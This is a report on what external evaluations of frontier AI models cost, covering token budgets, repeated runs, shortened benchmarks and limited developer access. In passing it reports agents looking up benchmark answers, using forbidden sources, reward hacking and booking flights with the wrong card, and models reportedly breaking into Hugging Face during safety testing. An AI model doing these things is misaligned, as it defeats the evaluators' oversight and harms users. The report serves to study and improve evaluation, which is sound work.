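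The token cap also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models in the July study, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less reliable because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours, so AISI was probably extrapolating beyond its own tasks.

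For models released over the previous year, the trend in measured progress was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a doubling every 40 to 50 days at that budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

AISI knew that the 2.5-million-token cap understated what models could do, but kept it because using the same cap each time makes models from different years comparable. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

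A small budget can also be enough to rank models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open-weight models with the closed models that performed most like them, using 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The matches stayed the same at 50 million tokens. Token caps are most harmful when a decision depends on the absolute level of a capability.

### How a model could slip under a risk threshold

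Suppose a government requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve 20% of a set of hard cyber tasks. The model under test is the one from AISI's example, which solves 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Between those budgets, its success rate follows the logarithmic formula.

A tester who can afford 2 million tokens per run reports 5%, far below the 20% threshold. At 10 million tokens, the result is 17.5%, still below the threshold. The model reaches 20% only at about 14 million tokens. The first two results are accurate for their budgets, but anyone who takes them as the most the model can do will conclude that it doesn't need the safeguards.

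Saving on repeats causes a different problem. If the tester allows 50 million tokens but can pay for only 50 runs, the expected result is 15 successes. The 95% margin of error is then about 13 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 43%, and the test cannot show that the model has crossed the line. With 500 runs, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. (Both margins assume independent runs. Repeated runs of the same few tasks would tell the tester less.)

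Testers who attempt a long task only once may not discover that a model can complete it. In AISI's May tests, GPT-5.5 completed one such task, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail a single attempt 70% of the time, but would fail all ten attempts only about 3% of the time.

A low score can also make a threshold look further away than it is. Suppose the threshold is an 80% time horizon of 8 hours. At 2.5 million tokens, the best models' measured horizon was about 2 hours, two doublings short. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at that budget, which would leave more than nine months to prepare. At 50 million tokens, the same models' measured horizon was 14 hours, so they had already crossed the threshold.

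The right testing budget depends on whose use of the model the threshold concerns. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the expensive end of the curve shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, while the cheap end shows what people with little money could. A tester concerned about amateurs may need only the cheap end, but one concerned about governments or organized crime needs the expensive end as well.

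Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is what someone should expect to pay to get a task done once. Epoch calculated its figure of about $44,000 per solved Erdős problem in the same way.

The cost per success is high at small budgets because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will never succeed. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to get good estimates without overspending.

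Choosing the budget that minimizes tokens per success works poorly for finding a model's ceiling. If every run of the example model uses its whole budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens at a cap of 2 million, about 37 million at a cap of 3 million, and 167 million at a cap of 50 million. The average is lowest at a cap of about 3 million tokens per run, where the model solves 8% of tasks. A tester who chose that cap would report a model well below the 20% threshold.

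AISI is also working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, where the tester keeps raising the cap until the model stops solving harder tasks. This suits risk assessment better, but the tester has to pay for at least one budget beyond the point where the gains stop, so AISI is trying to forecast expensive results from cheaper runs.

### Where more compute adds little

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or missing. A model answering a medical question has no comparable way to check its answer. But its answers still varied between attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten attempts and counted the best one, the share of HealthBench questions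 answered to a set standard rose from 50% to 78%. Testers could use that gain only if they had a reliable way to pick the best answer.

More reasoning can also fail to improve accuracy, or even reduce it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000. They compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Their abstract overstates this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", since the 21 include ties.

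The result is weak evidence about large token budgets. Three of the four models compared were from Anthropic, and high effort for those models meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, whereas AISI varied the total budget of a run by tens of millions of tokens. The models were also from 2025, and AISI found that older models made less use of extra compute.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reported that models often solved more agent tasks overall at higher effort, but failed some that the same model had solved at lower effort. A tester who runs only the highest setting can therefore miss tasks the model can solve. Covering several settings means paying for the benchmark several times.

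Long runs also bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. It measured solution quality in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

Independent parallel attempts served as the baseline for the agents. With ten times as many attempts as a rival, the odds of having the best one are ten to one, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds exactly 400 points under this baseline. The agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets every system gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase. At that stage, continuing a run added less than using the same tokens for independent attempts would have.

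This leaves open whether a tester should pay for one long run or several shorter ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested did worse when their budget was split among ten attempts than when it was all spent on one. Independent attempts help only if each has enough tokens to make progress on the problem.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving other AI models through further training. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. This is consistent with AISI's findings, because a logarithmic curve also rises fastest at the start. The plateau in scores on harder tasks does challenge those findings. When an agent started with the wrong strategy, more tokens helped it refine that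 strategy but not find a better one.

Something similar may have happened to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that AISI tested on The Last Ones. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although it had a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

The effect of larger token budgets is harder to judge in software engineering. In March, AISI noted that METR's results suggest the gains at high token budgets may not hold for all software tasks, and the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro are consistent with that. But Epoch's MirrorCode runs, in which models spent hours or days rebuilding whole programs, show that some software tasks need very large budgets. The small gains on SWE-Bench Pro may reflect the length of its tasks more than the nature of software tasks in general.

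### What AISI's runs cost

Single runs in AISI's March study were cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged less than $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on most harder ones, though a few tasks approached $100.

A much higher figure became widely known in April 2026, just after AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. Breunig used this figure to argue that security was becoming a spending contest, in which defenders have to spend more tokens finding weaknesses than attackers spend exploiting them.

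Crosley (2026) later explained in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that $12,500 is the cost of 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output price of $125 per million. The input price was $25 per million, and an agent reads far more than it writes. If all the tokens had been input at the full rate, the attempt would have cost $2,500. The $12,500 is therefore a maximum, reached only if the model wrote all 100 million tokens itself.

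Caching brings the cost down much further. Alderson, in *Watch out for cache read costs*, argues that re-reading cached input is probably the largest part of an agent's bill. AISI reported in July that a 100-million-token run on one of its cyber ranges (simulated networks such as The Last Ones) cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. That is about $0.85 per million tokens. The list price of these models was $5 per million for input and $25 for output, so the great majority of the tokens must have been cached.

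For the open-weight models, AISI estimated a cost of $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6, so Crosley multiplied $85 by five and estimated that a Mythos Preview run would have cost a few hundred dollars. The estimate is rough because the two models may differ in how much they write and how much of their input is cached. Also, none of the models that AISI priced completed the range, and as of October 2, 2026, Crosley had found no published price for a run that did. But if the estimate is roughly right, the ten attempts cost about $4,000 in total instead of $125,000.

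The larger expense comes from the number of runs. At AISI's average of $10 per run, running each of 100 tasks ten times costs $10,000 for every combination of model and scaffold.

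## What does a full outside evaluation cost, and how far can the bill be cut?

The best-documented costs of complete evaluations come from public benchmarks of AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues spent roughly $40,000, at September 24, 2025 prices, on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service. That paid for 21,730 runs with nine models, an average of about $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports, however, that costs on HAL's 50 software tasks ranged from $0.08 a task with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort.

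HAL also includes GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. One agent's pass through GAIA cost a median of $140 and at most $2,829, before any discount for caching. According to Hugging Face, the most expensive pass used OpenAI's o3 and got 28.5% of the questions right, while another agent got 57.6% right for $1,686.

Benchmarks with longer tasks cost more. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A 12-hour attempt with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 and grading it cost $66, which comes to $9,320 for all 20 papers. Hugging Face puts the total at about $9,500, including the graphics processor (GPU) each agent used for its experiments. Each agent also had $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's service in case an experiment needed it, so the bill could in principle be much higher.

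*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each agent gets 24 hours and one GPU per competition, so one pass through all 75 takes 1,800 GPU-hours. The GPU time costs $2,700 at Hugging Face's prices, nearly half of the total of about $5,500. The rest pays for tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview.

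*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design AI experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282 per run, including GPU time. It ran six times on each of seven tasks, so testing it cost about $11,800.

| Evaluation | What the bill buys | Bill | Prices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, 21,730 runs | about $40,000 | September 2025 |
| GAIA | one agent, 165 questions, once each | median $140, at most $2,829 | by March 2026 |
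| PaperBench | one agent, 20 papers, once each, with grading | about $9,500 | March 2025 |
| MLE-bench | one agent, 75 competitions, once each, with GPU | about $5,500 | 2024 model, GPU rate of April 2026 |
| TasteVal | one model, 7 tasks, six times each, with GPU | about $11,800 | autumn 2026 |

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes the average cost per task of running newer models through its Intelligence Index, a bundle of evaluations. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a task cost $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and $0.82 at low effort. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score as Astra at maximum effort but cost $7.63 per task. On a separate benchmark of long office projects, Artificial Analysis reported in July 2026 that a task cost $17.79 with Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 with Claude Fable 5.

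### What eight repeats buy

HAL's $40,000 paid for one run of each task with each combination of model and scaffold. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs would cost about $320,000, and that eight runs of PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 for one agent. HAL has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

A single run per task can overstate how reliable an agent is. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs of a task. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed in all eight runs only 0.6⁸ = 1.7% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the agent must solve some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. A tester who runs each task once can't tell which tasks the agent solves reliably.

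Repeats are a less efficient way to pin down an average score. If a tester runs *m* tasks *r* times each, then

variance of the average score = (*B* + *W*/*r*) / *m*

where *B* measures how much success rates differ between tasks and *W* how much results vary between runs of the same task. Repeats shrink only the second part. Suppose the success rates of 50 tasks range evenly from 0% to 100%, so that *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. One run of each task gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, and eight runs give 9 points. For the same money, a tester could run 400 different tasks once each and get a margin of 5 points.

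That comparison applies when the tester wants to know about all tasks of this kind. If only those 50 tasks matter, *B* drops out of the calculation, and eight repeats narrow the margin from 11 points to 4.

TasteVal shows how little repeated runs help when an evaluation has few tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best human expert needs 2.3 times as much computation for experiments as Opus 5.5 to reach the same result. Even with six runs per task, the 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differ so much from task to task, so more runs of the same tasks would barely narrow it.

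Testers can also use repeats to estimate how often at least one of several attempts would succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs contains a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 2 successes in 16 runs, the success rate for a single attempt is 12.5%, but eight attempts would include a success 77% of the time. Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times on MLE-bench and found that it earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. At about $5,500 a pass, an outsider would have paid $88,000 for those 16 passes. Chan and colleagues did the work at OpenAI.

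### The price of ruling out a rare failure

Some safety questions take far more runs than a benchmark provides. Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent cheats, or deletes files it shouldn't touch, in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% at the rate the tester wants to rule out:

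0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The table shows what this would cost at $10 a run, the average in AISI's March 2026 cyber tests, and at $2,600 a run, the cost of Epoch's 19-day MirrorCode run.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure | At $10 a run | At $2,600 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about $3,000 | about $780,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about $30,000 | about $7.8 million |
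| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about $300,000 | about $78 million |

At $10 a run, a well-funded group could afford the 2,995 runs needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. For tasks as long as the MirrorCode run, time would be a problem as well as money, because 2,995 runs of 19 days each add up to 156 years of agent time.

A model that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. A test that allows one failure takes about 4,740 runs, which cost $47,000 or $12 million.

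Catching a model that fails often costs much less. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100, seeing two failures takes about 200 runs on average, which cost $2,000 at the lower price. A model with a true rate of only 1 in 1,000 would have less than a 2% chance of failing at least twice in 200 runs.

Ordinary benchmarks involve too few runs to settle such questions. Jaffe and Sherburn found no reward hacking (scoring in ways the task forbids) in the final submissions of Opus 5.5. But finding none in 42 runs rules out only rates above about 7%, and the check may have missed something. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues caught agents using forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code, in 10 of 646 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who ran each of the benchmark's 20 papers once would have a 73% chance of seeing no cases.

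### Human comparisons and other costs

A tester who wants to know whether a model outperforms an expert also has to pay experts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 of them, with at least two attempting each task. The average run cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour, GPU time and the AI agent that wrote the experts' code. If each expert made one run, the human comparison cost about $219,000, more than 18 times as much as testing Opus 5.5. But the same comparison was used for all 20 models, so it cost about $11,000 per model.

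Writing tasks and setting up benchmarks also take skilled labor, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that cost. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours on each task they wrote. For each paper in PaperBench, writing the grading guide with one of the paper's original authors took weeks. According to Kapoor and colleagues, setting up a single benchmark before HAL could take one person a week.

### Savings that leave the test alone

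A tester can cut some costs without changing the test. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to the scaffold to use caching better. This cut the tested model's API costs about fivefold, with no difference in measured performance.

In the evaluation's main design, the tested model proposes experiments, a separate agent carries them out, and other models monitor the exchange. In a simpler setup, Claude Opus 4.8 did everything itself, which cut the average cost from $190 to $101 per run and produced about the same result. However, the uncertainty was large enough to hide a moderate difference, and the simpler setup no longer isolates skill at designing experiments.

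Evaluators can also save money by using cheaper AI graders. Starace and colleagues compared AI graders with human ones using F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83, almost the same as o1's 0.84, at less than a tenth of the price. GPT-4o-mini cost only $8 per paper, but it scored 0.59, not far above the 0.49 for random grading.

### Asking fewer questions

Testers can save a lot of money on static tests, where a model answers each question in one go, by dropping questions. HELM, a Stanford evaluation from 2022, cost roughly $100,000 for 30 models. Hugging Face describes later work that found almost the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation, which would cut the bill to between $500 and $1,000. That work led to Flash-HELM, a method that first runs cheap, rough tests on every model, then runs detailed tests only on the top candidates.

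tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the two. With 100 well-chosen questions, a tester can estimate a model's score on MMLU, an exam of 14,000 questions, to within about 2%.

The same theory explains which tasks are worth running. A task's result gives information about the model's ability in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving the task. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50%, but less than 0.05 when the chance is 95% and the tester already knows roughly what will happen.

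Ndzomga applied this idea to agents by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of a test by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3 if the remaining tasks cost the average amount. (Hugging Face gives a factor of 2 to 3.5.) Even then, HAL with eight repeats would cost roughly $100,000 to $180,000.

Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they already have few tasks. Those in Ndzomga's study had between 45 and 307, and an agent's success on one task did little to predict its success on another. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a subset of tasks that works for one set of agents may not work for another.

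Ndzomga tested several ways of choosing tasks for a shortened benchmark, including on agents with scaffolds that weren't used to choose the tasks. With the best method in each test, the shortened benchmark ranked at least 90% of agent pairs in the same order as the full one. It was much worse at predicting scores. Its predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores under the easiest conditions, 65% with unfamiliar scaffolds and 54% when Ndzomga split the agents at random.

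The share of tasks a tester can drop also varies between benchmarks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results to find how many tasks are needed to reach the same decisions as the full benchmark. AppWorld needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided, although 35% was enough when the decision depended on a difference of 10 points. A tester who cuts a new benchmark to a quarter of its tasks can't know beforehand whether that will be enough.

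Another approach is to write a cheaper test that imitates the expensive one. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write such tests, which could cost at most $30 to run on any one model. The best of these tests ordered about 75% of model pairs the same way as the established benchmarks. Guessing would match 50%, and no test could match more than 91%, because the established benchmarks order some pairs differently from each other. A sample of 120 public tasks, chosen at random within quotas, matched 68%.

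The scores themselves were much further off. On a scale where 100 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement, the best of the agents' tests reached 23. A tester who spent $30 could roughly tell which model is better, but could hardly tell how well either would score on the established benchmarks.

A version of PaperBench in which agents write the code but don't have to run it costs about $4,200, compared with $9,320 for the full test. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's results on the two versions, so results on the cheaper version explain less than a quarter of the variation in results on the full one. Scores on the cheaper version are also much higher, at 43% for o1 compared with 24% on the full test.

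### Stopping early and forecasting the rest

Testers can also save money by ending runs early. On PaperBench, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour, and Starace and colleagues suggest that shorter runs could cut costs further. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with 24 hours for each and in 11.8% with 100 hours. A tester might reasonably decide that the extra 76 hours aren't worth paying for.

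But a cutoff that suits one model may be too early for the next. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the first 30 of their 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. A 30-hour limit chosen to suit GPT-5 would have cut off late improvements in about twice as large a share of the newer model's runs.

A safer way to cut the bill is to stop repeating a task once the question is answered. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a long cyberattack and the tester plans ten attempts. If the only question is whether the model can do it, the tester can stop at the first success, after 3.2 attempts on average. That saves about two thirds of the money, but the tester no longer gets a good estimate of how often the model succeeds.

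Evaluators can also use cheap runs to forecast the results of expensive ones. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks within 2.5 million tokens and 30% within 10 million, and its success rate rises with the logarithm of the tokens, as it did in AISI's cyber tests. The forecast for 40 million tokens is then 40%. With 100 independent runs that stop at 10 million tokens, this forecast has a margin of error of about 13 points. Running all 100 to 40 million tokens would reduce the margin to about 10 points but cost up to four times as much. Forecasting is therefore good value if the same trend holds beyond 10 million tokens.

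Short runs may not predict how agents do in longer ones. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task where agents estimated redshift, a measure of how much light from distant objects is stretched. Agents with no extra information did worse with a longer time budget, probably because they spent the extra time pursuing a wrong approach. Those that knew what form the solution should take did better with more time, and those with the full procedure got the same score at every budget. This is only one task, picked as a clear example, but a forecast from short runs would have needed a different curve for each group.

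AISI has the same difficulty forecasting minimum informative budgets, the token limits beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks. Evaluators usually run a test because there is a new model, and the forecast is least reliable when that model behaves differently from the ones used to fit the curve.

### Paying for a run only once

According to Hugging Face, groups keep paying for runs that others already paid for partly because most testers publish little more than a final score. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for detailed results, along with tools that convert records from popular testing software, including AISI's Inspect. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results.

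Researchers can also use shared records to study questions that the original testers never asked. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their HAL runs, about 2,400 per model. When they used AI to search some of these logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online and agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. If a search of all 2,400 of one model's runs found no case of a misbehavior that could have occurred in any of them, that would rule out a rate above about 1 in 800, and the only new expense would be reading the logs.

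Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. This looks exaggerated for agent benchmarks, since using a result twice halves the cost and mid-difficulty filtering saves about as much. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks like MLE-bench, where agents train models and there is no general way to shorten the test. Reuse also keeps all the tasks, including the hardest.

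Some researchers already reuse results. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) compares a new agent with published MLE-bench scores because running the whole benchmark for every rival would have cost too much. The new agent had two GPUs, while Chan and colleagues had given theirs one. This difference may not matter much, since GPT-4o scored about the same with two GPUs as with one. But GPT-4o apparently never tried to use the second GPU, and a newer agent might.

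A researcher needs to know how an old result was produced to judge whether it is a fair comparison, and publications often leave that out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of well-known agent benchmarks whose papers disclosed almost nothing about inference cost. Even a model's name can be misleading, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a service without notice.

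Publishing test material can spoil it for later use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied agents that search the web while answering medical questions (*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026). Some agents found the questions and answers online, which raised scores by up to 4%. For this reason, Jaffe and Sherburn keep the TasteVal tasks private, so other groups can't check the results by running the tasks themselves. Archives also don't help with a newly released model until somebody has run it.

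### Why a correct ranking can miss what a model can do

A shortened test or a small token budget is often enough for a company choosing between two agents, but not for an evaluator who has to determine whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Past agents usually solved 40 of them, solved another 30 about half the time, and almost never solved the remaining 30. The mid-difficulty filter keeps only the middle 30. A new model solves 28 of these and takes first place. Its score would be 28 out of 30 whether it could solve half of the hardest tasks or none of them.

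The filter selects tasks that match the ability of past agents, so it works worst for a model much better than they were. A model that solves 95% of the selected tasks gives the tester less than a fifth as much information per task as one that solves half of them. Ndzomga recommends going back to the full benchmark for "major capability transitions", which is when a safety evaluator most needs a result.

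MLE-bench's own cheaper option has the same weakness. Chan and colleagues suggest that groups short of computing power run only the 22 easiest competitions, for which an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours. This saves about 70% of the GPU time but doesn't test the model on the 15 competitions that would take an engineer more than ten hours.

A tester looking for the limit of a model's abilities could drop the easy tasks instead, but this would save little because those tasks are cheap to run. By AISI's rough figures, an hour-long task uses about a thousand times as many tokens as a one-minute task. In a test with 50 tasks of each length, removing all the short ones would cut the token bill by well under 1%.

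## Is cost the main obstacle for external evaluators, or are time and access?

Anyone with enough money can run a released model as often as they like. Before release, an outsider can run it only with the developer's permission, and the developer decides for how long and in what form. Evaluators complain about both the cost and the developer's restrictions, and they disagree about which does more harm.

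### The case for cost

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that benchmarks that accurately measure a model's hacking skills are becoming too expensive to build, because larger tests use more and more compute. Researchers in the EvalEval Coalition say that external evaluators run out of money before they reach any technical limit.

The effect of cost is clearest for models that are already on sale. Evaluators can buy tokens for these models without special permission, yet HAL paid for only one run of each task, and ARC Prize did not retest six models on ARC-AGI-3 because of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of testing the best available model is also rising several-fold each year.

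Evaluators are short of time partly because they are short of money. A tester who can pay for 500 runs at once doesn't have to wait for them one after another, and some developers sell a faster service at a higher price.

Evaluators also have costs other than tokens. Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model had run. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*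 (2026) that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money", but he was talking about funding for evaluators in general.

### The case for access

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their unreleased models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, similarly told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He therefore wants laws that require outside testing.

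The best evidence that time and access are the main obstacles is that well-funded evaluators also get little time to test models. AISI can afford runs of 50 or 100 million tokens, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

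Dependence on the developer could also affect what evaluators write. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that developers can use future access to influence current evaluations. An evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism if it fears not being invited back. He illustrates this with an invented example, which shows the incentive but not how often evaluators act on it.

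Access may also get harder as models improve. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, warned in early 2025 that evaluators' access was already significantly limited and that stricter security would limit it further. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that even a long testing period before release comes too late, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during safety testing the week before Axios published its article. Outside evaluators cannot buy access to a model that is still being trained, whatever their budget.

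Chan's explanation works less well for expensive benchmarks. If a law required developers to supply the compute for outside tests, evaluators would pay less, though the tests would use just as much computation. The law would not lower the price of Canal's software flaws, and it would not help groups that test models after release unless it covered them too.

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

The clearest documented example of a short testing window is SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, then received only four business days, or six calendar days.

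SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes a list of questions about those conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio got. On access, Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement of "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but point out that the standard does not specify which kind of access is needed when.

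SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the planned product, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. SecureBio's reports state which versions it tested, for how long, and whether the access was too limited to assess a risk. For some evaluations, it asks the company that developed the model to cover the costs.

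These rules help readers judge how far to trust a result. They don't require the developer to provide anything, and an evaluator who gets four days has to choose between a limited test and no test.

External evaluators commonly have little time to test a model before release. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. AEF-1 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

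According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses by using existing benchmarks and simple prompts. They usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold that suits the model or re-run tests that failed for technical reasons. A new model is most likely to need that work when it differs a lot from its predecessors. Astra did, at least in hacking, where OpenAI called it a significant step up and said that it met the company's Critical threshold. A model that meets this threshold can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. SecureBio had four days for its evaluation, but that evaluation was about biology, and the cyber testers may have had more or less time.

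Developers have reasons to keep windows short. A longer window can delay a release and takes up the time of staff who support the evaluators. The model may also change during those 20 days, so that evaluators test a different version from the one the company releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may choose the timing and depth of outside assessments to suit the model, the risk and the assessor. This is sensible for a minor update, where a brief check of the developer's own tests may be enough, but giving evaluators only four days with a flagship model is harder to defend on these grounds.

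### What each level of access can show

Time is little help if the developer provides the wrong version of the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access by how much of a model's inner workings the tester can see and change. A version without safeguards still counts as black-box, because the tester sees only what the model writes.

| Access | What the tester can use | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
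|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, after release | The product with its safeguards | What can a customer get the model to do? | What could it do without the safeguards? |
| Black-box, before release | Prompts and answers, sometimes the model's written reasoning or a version without safeguards | Can the model do a dangerous task if it doesn't refuse? | Does it have abilities that none of the prompts brought out? |
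| Grey-box | Also token probabilities, some internal values, and fine-tuning (further training) on the tester's data | Can a little extra training bring out a hidden ability? | What happens inside the model when it misbehaves? |
| White-box | Also all activations and gradients (which show how changing an internal value changes the output), and fine-tuning toward any goal | Do the model's internal states suggest that it is lying? | How will the model behave outside the test? |

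SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models show how much it matters which version of a model evaluators can use. For the GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous biology questions, but the model still refused many tasks because of its training. On ABLE, a test of protein design with possible harmful uses, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions, even though SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times, compared with 10 for other models. The model explicitly refused one of the nine tasks in every run.

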